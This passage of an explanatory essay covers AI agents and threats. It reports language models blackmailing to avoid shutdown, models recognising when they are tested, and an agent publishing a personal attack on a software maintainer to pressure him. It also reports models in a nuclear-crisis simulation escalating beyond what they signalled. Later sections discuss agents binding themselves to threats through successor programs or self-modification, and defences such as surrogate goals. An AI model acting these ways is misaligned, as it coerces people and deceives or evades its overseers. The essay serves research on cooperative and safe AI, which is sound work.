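After this training, a model in the blackmail scenario still considered using the affair. It rejected the idea as manipulative, noted that the company's leadership had properly approved the shutdown, and decided to comply. Its reasons did not include the chance that Johnson might refuse or that someone might punish it. Penalties and retaliation, the usual deterrents, make a threat less worthwhile to the threatener, whereas this training seems to have changed whether the model would make a threat that it still thought might work.

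### What a clean score shows

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same research, reports that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. The improvement is unlikely to come only from descriptions of the test in the models' training data. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their training experiments on models that had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the scenario, and misbehaviour fell sharply in those models too.

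Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the tests. Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models. Anthropic did not use the test-like scenarios to train Opus 4.5 or later models, so their clean scores are better evidence of a general change than those of the two earlier models.

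Models can also recognise the test. Anthropic withheld the full results for Haiku 4.5, the first model in the run of perfect scores, because it often remarked that it was in a test and Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to be representative, according to the technical report quoted by Willison. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that misbehaviour increased in some cases when researchers suppressed internal activity linked to recognising fake or suspicious content. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5 can largely tell tests from real use internally, though this has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

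The original blackmail scenario is less useful as a test now that it is widely known. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes a repeat of the test on models from several developers. None of them chose blackmail, and the answers cut off by a length limit were refusals up to that point. The paper concludes that a real test needs harder and less public scenarios.

Even without these problems, a model that never blackmails anyone in 1,000 independent runs could still have a true blackmail rate as high as about 0.3 per cent in that scenario (at the 95 per cent confidence level). More runs would narrow that range, but they would not measure the rate in a different scenario.

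In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found that newer models still misbehaved in other simulated scenarios, secretly changing code and helping a user to hide fraud. They also mention a real incident in which a volunteer who maintained widely used software rejected code written by an AI agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. The agent inflicted the harm first and used it as pressure, like Schelling's landlord who turns off the water.

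### A nuclear crisis between two models

The blackmail tests had no real target, so nobody could refuse. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set models against each other in a simulation where either side could refuse a demand and the other could then respond. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

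On every turn, both models simultaneously chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender, through sanctions and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Each model also signalled what it intended to do, but could act differently. The opponent saw the signal and the action only after the turn ended. The side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A side won outright if it got far enough ahead. Otherwise, the side leading when time ran out won.

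Nuclear threats rarely made opponents back down. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions for which he could see the opponent's next move. These ranged from announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration to using them, and opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of them. Opponents also de-escalated after 77 of 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", or 27 per cent. They de-escalated less often after the use of tactical nuclear weapons. The paper's main text gives a rate of 18 per cent, while its appendix counts 4 cases out of 28, or 14 per cent.

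De-escalation meant only that the opponent did something less aggressive on the next turn. The models could choose from eight kinds of concession, but none did. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. The 25 per cent is therefore not comparable with the 20 per cent success rate that Sechser and Fuhrmann give for real nuclear-armed states, since they counted only full compliance as success. It would also help to know how often opponents de-escalated after milder actions. A rate of 10 per cent would mean that nuclear threats had some effect, and a rate of 40 per cent would mean that they made matters worse.

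### Why the models seldom gave way

The scoring gave a target good reason to refuse. If one side launches a tactical nuclear strike, the other loses ground by answering with an all-out conventional attack and loses even more by pulling back. It can hold its position only by matching or exceeding the strike. Both sides lose military forces as the fighting escalates, but the winner depends on territory.

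Under the same rule, a threat could gain territory even if nobody believed it. Once either side had used a nuclear weapon, threatening the enemy's cities gained more territory than another tactical strike would. Before that, the simulation treated such a threat as a lesser one. Claude threatened cities in 64 per cent of its games and never attacked them. It could get much of the benefit just by making the threat, so we can infer little about whether it was bluffing from the fact that it never carried one out.

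Compellence depends on the target giving in. Payne concludes that nuclear escalation served as compellence because it gained territory, even though it rarely made opponents back down. But taking territory from a target that is still resisting is ordinary force, and a simulation that rewards territorial gains will produce a lot of escalation whether or not the threats work.

The game also left little room for a settlement. Fearon asked why states fight when both would do better with a deal, but in Payne's simulation every gain in territory for one side is a loss for the other, so no deal is better for both if the players care only about winning. The instructions did not say that only winning mattered, and GPT-5.2 sometimes behaved as if other things mattered too. Two copies of it played all 40 turns without going beyond declaring that nuclear weapons were under consideration. In *Inter-Agent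 Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) simulated talks about scheduling a meeting, in which language models did have a deal available. They found that coercion often won the preferred slot but also often ended the talks with no deal.

The roles that Payne gave the models probably discouraged concessions too. He told them in one scenario that allies would defect if the leader seemed weak, and in another that defeat would mean the end of the government and the imprisonment or execution of its leaders. One of the two leaders had a reputation for unpredictable and dramatic behaviour, so Gemini was partly following its brief when it played that leader and described its unpredictability as a strategic tool.

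Payne replies that the roles cannot explain everything, because models with the same instructions behaved very differently, and each kept behaving in its own way when it switched sides. This is good evidence that the models differ, but it doesn't show how any of them would treat a threat if its instructions had described compromise as acceptable.

### Signals that did not match actions

Payne counted a signal as matching the action if the two were close on a numerical scale of aggression that the models could not see.

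| Model | Action matched signal | More aggressive than signalled | Less aggressive than signalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

Claude's behaviour varied with the stakes in a way the averages don't show. When little was at stake, its actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time, but at the lower nuclear levels they went further than it had signalled 70 per cent of the time. An opponent that had learned to trust Claude's signals in border skirmishes would have been badly misled at the nuclear levels. GPT-5.2 more often announced drastic action and then did something milder, and its opponents came to describe it as a bluffer.

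Even so, Claude's explicit threats worked only slightly more often than GPT-5.2's. Opponents de-escalated after 29 per cent of Claude's and 27 per cent of GPT-5.2's. Claude made only 34 such threats, so the comparison is rough. Because GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285, the overall rate for explicit threats mostly reflects how opponents responded to that one model. Still, the similar rates fit a game in which targets had almost as much reason to resist threats they believed as threats they didn't.

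### Deadlines and forced accidents

GPT-5.2's restraint largely disappeared when games had a deadline. In nine of the games, the only limit the models knew of was a maximum of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline, and won six out of eight with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its five games without a deadline (counting the game against itself) and in all eight with one. Claude's record fell from six wins out of six without a deadline to two out of six with one.

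In a contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind on the fifteenth and last turn. It reasoned that it had no later turn to recover and would certainly lose without using nuclear weapons. It launched a limited nuclear strike and won. On the last turn, an opponent cannot retaliate and the attacker has no reputation left to protect. The same conditions made it easier for BlackCat's operators to cheat their partner before closing down. A last-turn strike is not really a threat, because the target learns of it only when it is too late to comply.

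The effect is large, but the deadline may not explain all of it. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, some of them much more alarming. In one, according to the instructions, the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and failing to strike first meant certain destruction. Separating the two influences would require playing the same scenario with and without a deadline.

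The simulation also forced some escalation on the models. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps more extreme. The opponent could not tell that this was an accident. At least one accident happened in 86 per cent of the games.

All-out nuclear attacks occurred three times, two of them by accident after GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme. In one of these, it had ordered several tactical strikes on military targets while trying to avoid population centres, and the program raised this by three steps to a full attack. Gemini chose the third attack deliberately, on the fourth turn of the scenario that warned of an imminent enemy launch, and explained it as pre-emption. None of the three shows a model deciding to destroy cities because the other side had refused a demand.

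With only 21 games, a few different results could change the findings. GPT-5.2's poor record without deadlines comes from three losses to Claude and one to Gemini. The 268 nuclear-level actions are a larger sample, but they are not independent tests of whether threats work, because many come from the same games, where one early escalation could set off a long exchange. Newer models have also replaced all three that Payne tested. Kutasov and colleagues started much of their retraining from Claude Sonnet 4, so its conduct in these games is weak evidence about later Claude models.

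## AI agents that can bind themselves to threats or to refusals

The models in the blackmail test and in Payne's simulation had no equivalent of Alice's self-firing button, so nothing bound them to carry out their threats. AI agents may become much better than people at binding themselves in this way. A target could use the same ability to bind itself never to give in.

### How an AI agent could tie its own hands

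*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes "soft" commitments, which penalize backing down, from "hard" ones, which remove the option. The self-firing button is a hard commitment. Alice could make a soft one with a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out by fixed rules. She deposits $600, and the contract destroys it if Bob refuses and she fails to press the button. Pressing costs her $500, so after a refusal she would rather press than lose the $600. Clifton notes that the law doesn't usually let a threatener ask to be locked up for failing to carry out a threat. A smart contract needs no court, but it needs a reliable report of what Alice and Bob did.

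| Means of commitment | How it would bind an agent | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smart contract | The agent loses a deposit if it backs down | In use for digital money |
| Delegation | A machine acts without waiting for a person | In use in some weapons and trading systems |
| Inspectable code | The other side can read what the agent will do | Works for short programs, not for large neural networks |
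| Successor agent | The agent starts another program with fixed orders and leaves the decision to it | Simple scripts exist; an equally capable successor built for this purpose is conjecture |
| Self-modification | The agent removes its own ability to back down | Developers retrain models; an agent that rewrites itself to win a dispute is conjecture |

The simplest of these devices need little intelligence. With a tool for scheduling messages, the model in the blackmail test could have scheduled the evidence to go out at 5 p.m. unless someone cancelled the wipe. Self-modification is hard to rely on, because an agent that can rewrite itself to carry out a threat can also undo the change. It would also have to give up the ability to rewrite itself and convince the target that it had done so.

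A delegated threat is more believable the harder it is for anyone to intervene, so a threatener has a reason to shut people out. Doing so also removes the chance to correct a mistake. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure a nuclear counter-attack even if its leaders were dead. Leaving a person with a veto may do little to prevent mistakes. In 2003 an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane over Iraq, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it.

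An agent must also prove that the code it shows is the code that controls it. Clifton imagines two robots that exchange programs and then each press a button. Even if both programs are genuine, neither robot can tell from the code alone that the other program's output will move the other robot's finger. AI systems also lack some of the signals that people use, such as visible anger, which can make a threat believable without a commitment device, even when carrying it out would hurt the person who made it.

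### The race to commit first

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins if the other driver can still steer. Clifton uses the game to represent two agents that can each commit to carrying out a threat unless the other gives up a prize. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

| | B holds back | B commits |
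|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A commits** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Suppose A thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that B has already committed, and that otherwise B will see A's commitment and give way. Committing is then worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 to A. Waiting is worth −0.05, since A loses 1 if B has committed and nothing if B hasn't. A therefore commits. If B reasons the same way at the same time, both commit and each loses 10.

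In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that agents who care only about the consequences of their actions are prone to commitment races. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and it will give in to any threat it believes, however the threat came about, unless it cares enough about its reputation. It therefore does best to commit before it learns what others have committed to. The race depends on the order in which agents learn about each other, so two agents that have never met could still be in one, each binding itself against opponents it only imagines.

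The agents crash because both misjudge the chance that the other has already committed. Each put it at 5 per cent, when it was certain. Committing is better than waiting as long as that chance is below 10 per cent. If both understood the game and each other's position, each could commit exactly 10 per cent of the time, and they would crash once in 100 games. Instead, they commit before they have thought about the other side's reasoning, and the race to commit first rewards them for cutting that thinking short. The incentive to commit is even stronger if A expects B to commit during any delay. A then expects to lose a full point by waiting, so committing looks better as long as the chance that B has already committed is below about 18 per cent.

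More thought might not help if the agents reach different conclusions about what is fair. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies heavily. One thinks it is bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When they meet years later, their commitments oblige them to fight.

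Suppose Alice and Bob must share 100 hours of computing time. Each hour is worth 1 to Bob and 2 to Alice, but Alice can use only 50 hours. The Nash solution gives her 50 hours, so she gains 100 and Bob gains 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives her about 33 hours, 17 fewer, so each gains about 67. Both rules are reasonable, but if Alice has bound herself to the first and Bob to the second, each sees the other as an extortionist.

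Kokotajlo argues that threats and costly fights may not be rare among AI systems, even if they are fairly rare among people. He says that people cannot easily bind themselves for life, whereas an AI could "just alter the code", and that powerful AI systems may have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. A friend of his, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but luckily for everyone, she couldn't make the commitment binding. He isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem, and the argument depends on agents being sophisticated enough to bind themselves but rash enough to do it early.

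*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an essay from April 2025, took the opposite view about superintelligent AI. It originally argued that an agent can escape the other side's influence by making its own commitment final before simulating the other side. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The essay now claims only that the method could stop a small overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster.

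Clifton suggests that agents could commit more carefully by demanding a particular split of the prize, rather than all of it, and threatening harm only if the other side rejects that split. In the game above, agents that each commit 10 per cent of the time lose 0.1 on average, so both should prefer any settlement that leaves them better off than that. The proposal still fails if they choose different splits, as Alice and Bob did. A compulsory delay before commitments take effect would give agents time to notice a clash, but each might then try to be the first to refuse to withdraw.

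If two countries watch each other closely, each is more likely to detect the other's doomsday device before it is finished. But greater openness could also encourage such commitments because, as Clifton points out, a driver in a game of chicken has less reason to throw out the steering wheel if nobody can see it happen.

### Programs that read each other

Binding commitments can also solve problems that defeat agents without them. In a single round of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two self-interested players both defect and score 1. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that they can do better if each hands the decision to a program that can read the other's code. Both could submit this one:

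```
if the other program is identical to this one:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. The two programs cooperate, and each player scores 3. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched scores at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair of programs is a program equilibrium.

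The program is brittle, because it defects against any program whose code differs from its own by even a space. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, discuss a sturdier design called DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"). It searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two copies of DupocBot both find the proof and cooperate if the maximum length is large enough. They do so even though the task seems circular, since each cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will. Duclaux and colleagues have put the theory into Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof.

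Alice can use the same method for extortion:

```
if Bob's program pays $1,000 on reading this one:
    leave the button alone
else:
    press the button
```

Bob's best reply is a program that pays, because he then keeps $9,000 instead of losing everything. Alice ends up with $11,000 and has no reason to change her program either. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes how, in general, programs that read each other can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. Alice can secure $10,000 by doing nothing, but Bob can't secure anything because she has the button. The equilibria therefore include every payment from zero to his entire $10,000.

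They also include one in which Bob's program never pays and Alice's never threatens. So reading code makes commitments believable, but it doesn't determine which player gives in. If Alice submits the threatening program and Bob submits the refusing one, she ends up with $9,500 and he ends up with nothing.

Dafoe and colleagues warn that progress on cooperation may also help with coercion, since commitment makes threats credible as well as promises. A more credible promise can itself help an extortionist. A ransomware gang that could prove it had deleted its copy of the stolen data would remove its targets' main reason for refusing to pay. Dafoe and colleagues ask whether commitments that need everyone's consent, such as contracts, might favour cooperation over coercion. That seems likely, because Bob would never sign a contract that obliged Alice to ruin him if he didn't pay her, although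 he might sign one after she had threatened him.

### What current models can read

Language models can already understand the code of simple strategies. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player who always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed comments and replaced the revealing class names, and 84 per cent of the time when they scrambled nearly all the names. Models made more mistakes with strategies that included random moves.

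Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other over ten rounds of revision. Before each revision, a copy could read its opponent's previous program. Copies told to deceive wrote programs containing feints but did not score much better than their opponents. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the best ones could probably now score well above these figures.

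An AI agent is still much harder to read than a page of code. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights, and nobody can inspect them and establish how it will respond to every possible threat. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds that agents may find it impractical to reveal their source code and that their commitment systems may be incompatible. Duclaux and colleagues therefore study partial transparency, in which an agent might question another without seeing its weights, or know only that both come from the same family of models. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency made more cooperation possible.

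### Revealing secrets on conditions

Tennenholtz's result assumes that players know everything about the game except each other's choices, so it leaves out the private information that Fearon blamed for many failed bargains. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) shows how agents could overcome this problem if they could make sharing their private information conditional on what the recipient has committed to do.

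Sometimes a party only needs to be able to prove what it knows. A country with a strong army can invite inspectors, so a country that turns them away looks weak. But inspectors may learn more than the country wants to reveal. In an example that DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt from Slantchev and Tarar, one country proposes a way to divide some territory with another, without knowing whether the other's army is strong. The second country also has a weak point in one of two places, and anyone who inspects the army will find out which.

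Suppose the territory is worth 1, and each side would lose 0.1 in a war. If the first country strikes the weak point, it gains 0.1 and the second country loses 0.4, but if it strikes the wrong place, it loses 0.2. It would lose 0.05 on average by guessing blindly, so it won't strike unless it has seen inside. The second country therefore keeps the inspectors out even if its army is strong, because it could lose 0.4 by letting them in, while the two sides together would lose only 0.2 in a war. If the first country thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it makes a low offer, and a strong opponent fights.

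With conditional disclosure, the second country would commit to reveal everything only to an opponent whose own commitment rules out the strike and guarantees the agreed division. An opponent without such a commitment would learn nothing and face punishment. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such commitments can sustain any feasible outcome in which each player expects at least what it would get if the others punished it as severely as they could. That includes every efficient outcome, where no player could do better without making another worse off.

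The proof needs strong assumptions. The players must start with the same beliefs about how likely each secret is, and they must be able to prove what they reveal. Their commitments must be binding and readable. They need a shared source of random numbers if the agreed outcome involves chance, and they must aim for the same one of the many outcomes that would work. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the necessary transparency and power to commit.

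They also give a version that doesn't require identical programs. Each program simulates the others and cooperates if they do, but with a small probability it cooperates without checking, so that the simulations don't go on forever. A player can exploit this by cheating, but if the probability is 1 per cent, the gain is at most about 2 per cent of the highest payoff in the game.

An agent that shows its code may also give away its secrets at once. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that agents could put copies of themselves in a secure digital box, where the copies could read each other in full and report only the agreed actions and disclosures. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents.

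Even if all this worked, it would prevent waste but not extortion. Bob's surrender of his whole $10,000 wastes nothing, since the money only changes hands. The agreements hold because anyone who breaks them would be punished, so a party that can punish severely enough can enforce a very unequal agreement.

### The case for never giving in

Once Alice has set the button to fire on Friday, paying costs Bob $1,000 and refusing costs him $10,000. Under causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it causes, Bob should pay. Alice set the button because she can follow this reasoning too. Some decision theorists conclude that Bob should be the kind of agent that refuses.

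Under updateless decision theory, an agent should choose the best policy for all the situations it might face, and follow that policy even after learning which situation it is in. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) applies this idea to a blackmailer who releases a computer virus and demands payment. If the blackmailer acts only against agents that would pay, an agent built to refuse does better. The agent should therefore refuse even when it sees that the virus is already out.

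Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) reach similar conclusions by a different argument in *Functional Decision Theory*. They treat a decision as the output of a procedure that may also be running elsewhere, for example in the mind of someone predicting the agent. Their central example is Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take either a closed box alone or the closed box and a second box containing $1,000. A predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. Under causal decision theory, the agent should take both, because the choice can't change what is already in the closed box. Agents who do so average $11,000, while those who take only the closed box average $990,000. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), published in the *Journal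 of Philosophy*, defends functional decision theory.

Suppose Alice studies Bob first, predicts his answer with 99 per cent accuracy, and threatens him only if she expects him to pay. If he would pay, she threatens him 99 times in 100, and he loses $990 on average. If he would refuse, she threatens him by mistake once in 100 times, and he loses everything when she does, so his average loss is $100.

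In that one case, Bob knows that the threat is real and that paying $1,000 would save him, yet under functional decision theory he should still refuse. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that this assumes we should judge whether a pattern of behaviour is rational by how good it is for the agent. A critic can agree that Bob benefits from being known to refuse and still think it irrational for him to refuse in this case. The disagreement matters less to someone designing an AI agent, who actually chooses its policy before any threat arrives and needs to know how many threats that policy would prevent.

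### Threateners that the policy doesn't stop

Refusing Alice costs ten times as much as paying her, so a policy of refusal is worthwhile only if a payer would face more than ten times as many threats as a refuser. With predictions that are 99 per cent accurate, a payer faces 99 times as many. At 90 per cent accuracy, a payer faces only nine times as many, and the refuser loses $1,000 on average, compared with $900 for the payer.

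If Alice can't tell refusers from payers at all, a refuser receives as many threats as anyone else. She can profit from threatening everybody as long as more than a third of them pay. Refusing then mostly benefits other people, as it does when a government makes no concessions to kidnappers. AI agents may have an advantage because thousands of copies of one model can follow the same policy. If more than two thirds of Alice's possible targets were copies of a model that always refused, she would lose money by threatening targets at random.

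In *Commitment and Observability in Games*, Bagwell (1995) found that the advantage of moving first disappears if the other side has even a slight chance of misreading the first move. A threatener that is already sure the target will pay may dismiss a sign of refusal as an error, in which case the target gains nothing by committing to refuse. Bagwell's result holds when neither side chooses at random, so it does not prove that imperfect signals are useless.

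A threatener may also commit before it considers the target's policy. Suppose Alice sets her button to demand money from whoever lives next door, and only then learns that her neighbor Bob never pays. She has already committed, so his policy can't change her decision. The argument for refusing requires her decision to depend on his policy, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that working out such dependencies is perhaps the largest open problem in their theory.

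Alice could use the same reasoning as the refuser and adopt a policy of punishing every refusal, however much this harms her, expecting that targets who foresee it will pay. If Bob has meanwhile adopted a policy of never paying, they are back in the game of Chicken, but neither can back down, so Alice carries out the threat. Kokotajlo describes becoming updateless as making many commitments at once, and thinks agents would have strong reasons to do it early. Decision theory doesn't determine which policy should prevail.

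Some threateners ignore the target's policy. They may want to do the harm anyway, like a blackmailer with a buyer for the story, or they may not be calculating at all. If language models learned to blackmail from science fiction, a target's reputation for refusing might not affect how often they try it. In Alice's case, refusing stops being worthwhile once a tenth of the threats she would face if her policy were to pay would also come if her policy were to refuse.

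These calculations include only the target's losses and assume a fixed demand of $1,000, although a threatener facing a known payer would probably ask for more. If the demand were $5,000, refusing would cost only twice as much as paying, so refusal would need to prevent just over half of the threats. Paying only small demands might work better than always paying or always refusing, but a threatener that could read this policy would demand the maximum as often as it could.

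### Refusing extortion without refusing to bargain

An agent that never gives in to extortion has to recognise it. Whether a demand is extortion depends on what would have happened without it, and the two sides may see that differently. In 1962 the United States assumed that Cuba should have no nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union thought countries could put missiles on their allies' territory, as the Americans had done in Turkey. If both had bound themselves never to yield to extortion, each could have treated the other's demands as extortion and refused them.

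If an agent commits to refusing threats, a narrow definition of "threat" would let a threatener disguise its demands as ordinary bargaining, while a broad one would make the agent refuse deals it should accept. People already risk refusing such deals. Clifton notes that in ultimatum games they usually reject very unequal splits, even though they then get nothing.

An agent unsure whether a demand is fair could refuse it some of the time. In the dispute over computing time, Bob thinks Alice is entitled to 33 hours and she asks for 50. If he accepts with a probability just under two thirds, she gets slightly less than 33 hours on average, so she gains nothing by exaggerating. If she believes that 50 is fair and won't lower her demand, the talks fail about a third of the time instead of every time. But Bob has to be able to show that he is choosing at random with those odds, and he needs some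 idea of what a fair demand would be.

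## Surrogate goals: making an executed threat harmless

A policy of refusal may prevent threats, but when it fails the target suffers the full harm. Another approach tries to reduce the harm when bargaining fails. In its simplest version, a simulated conflict that Clifton takes from Powell, two states let a trusted simulator draw the winner instead of going to war. Each has the same chance of winning as it would in a war, but avoids the harm of fighting.

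The states have to agree on the odds beforehand as well as accept the result, and two states that each feel sure of victory won't agree on the odds. Clifton suggests that a third party could estimate them from public information, but both states would have to trust that third party.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between advanced AI systems, proposes a version for AI agents in its 2026 research agenda. The agents would make the same demands as they would without a simulator, and would use it only if the talks failed. The Center cites single combat, in which two champions fight in place of two armies, as one precedent.

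### Threatening something that doesn't matter

Surrogate goals apply the same idea to threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice tells Bob to leave a local market or she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business. Suppose the market is worth $200 to either of them and the advertisements would cost Bob $300. Bob has left the decision to an AI agent, which gives in 80 per cent of the time. In the other 20 per cent, it refuses and Alice runs the advertisements, so they cost Bob $60 on average.

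Bob now gives his agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal concerning something he doesn't care about himself. The agent minds Alice burning $100 of her own money exactly as much as it minds her spending $100 on the advertisements. Alice can therefore threaten to burn the money instead.

| Alice's threat | If the agent gives in | If it refuses and Alice executes | Alice's average | Bob's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
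| Run the advertisements | Alice gains $200, Bob loses $200 | Alice loses $100, Bob loses $300 | +$140 | −$220 |
| Burn $100 | Alice gains $200, Bob loses $200 | Alice loses $100, Bob loses nothing | +$140 | −$160 |

The agent refuses, and Alice carries out her threat, as often as before. Bob still loses the market 80 per cent of the time, but his expected harm from execution falls from $60 to zero. Alice's prospects don't change. The average waste per threat falls from $80 to the $20 that Alice burns.

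According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea of surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Yudkowsky independently considered something similar. Baumann named it in 2017. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives the example of a target who fears for her life and makes herself care just as strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. An extortionist can then threaten to make the sphere instead of to kill her.

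Bob can't tell his agent to ignore burning money, because Alice would go back to the advertisements. The agent has to be willing to give up a $200 market to stop Alice from destroying her own banknotes, and Bob mustn't overrule it when it does. People would find it hard to acquire such a goal on purpose, which is why Baumann has AI systems in mind. He mentions people's anger at the burning of a flag or a holy book as a possible human parallel, but calls the comparison debatable.

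Baumann also suggests choosing a surrogate goal whose violation would do some good. For example, Bob's agent might dread Alice giving $100 to a hospital, so that even an executed threat would waste nothing. Baumann considers this variant especially brittle. One difficulty is that Alice might like the hospital too. She would then mind giving the money away less than burning it, and would have more reason to make the threat.

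### Why nobody has to predict the bargaining

A surrogate goal that works as intended is a safe Pareto improvement. This is a change to a game that is certain to leave no player worse off than they would have been in the original game, however the players would have played it (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021, *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*).

In their main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each leaves the decision to a representative, who can either send an army to claim the desert or only defend the country. Aliceland's payoff is listed first.

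| | Bobbesia claims | Bobbesia holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland claims** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland holds back** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

A country could also raise no army and send only its leader to claim the desert. If both did so, there would be no war and each would get 1. But neither representative will choose this by default, because an armed neighbour would invade.

Oesterheld and Conitzer propose that both countries forbid their representatives to raise an army and tell them to act as if a clash between the two leaders were as bad as a war. The representatives then face the same payoffs as before. If they would both have sent armies, they now both send leaders, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. The other outcomes are worth the same as before. Each country has to make its instructions depend on the other's, since otherwise one could send an army against an unarmed neighbour.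 Programs that read each other's code could do this.

An ordinary settlement is harder to agree on, because each side compares it with what it expects to get otherwise. Suppose the countries consider tossing a coin for the desert, which would give each an average payoff of 1. If each believes that the other would have backed down, each expects 2 without the toss and rejects it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add that a player has reason to claim such confidence whether or not it is genuine. Neither problem affects the plan to send leaders. A country that is certain of winning loses nothing by accepting the plan, and if it is wrong, it avoids a war.

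The guarantee depends on two assumptions about the representatives. The first is that they never choose an action that is worse than some other action whatever the opponent does, and that removing such actions wouldn't change how they play. The second is that they play two games with the same payoff structure in the same way, even if the actions have different names. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that names and context can matter, as in Schelling's work on how people coordinate, but leave this out of their model. It may matter a good deal in practice, because a negotiator who knows that nobody will get hurt may find it hard to fear a clash between two unarmed leaders as much as a war.

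Some games have no harmless outcome to put in place of the conflict. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that an outsider can sometimes supply one. In their version of Chicken, the two players get 6 points between them unless both drive on, in which case they lose 18. They could instead write their choices on paper and always act out a safe outcome worth 6. If both have written "drive on", they pay the outsider 24, so they still lose 18. The outsider buys the right to this payment in advance. If each player chooses to drive on one time in six, the payment falls due once in 36 games, so the right is worth two thirds of a point. The players have the same reasons to avoid both choosing "drive on", but that result now transfers money to the outsider instead of destroying value. Because the outsider profits from it, he must have no influence over their choices.

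### Teaching language models to treat both threats alike

A surrogate goal works only if the agent responds to a harmless threat as it would to a harmful one. Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can do this. They built 101 scenarios with the help of OpenAI's GPT-4 and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its business directory. Depending on the version, it threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant or to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

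| Method | How it works | Match between the two responses | Change when money burns without a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A prompt explains surrogate goals and asks the model to adopt one | Much the worst | Just over 5% with written reasoning, over 10% without |
| Fine-tuning | Further training teaches the model to answer surrogate threats as it answered ordinary ones | Best | About 9% |
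| Three steps | The model detects a surrogate threat, rewrites it as an ordinary one and answers the rewritten version | Close second | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |

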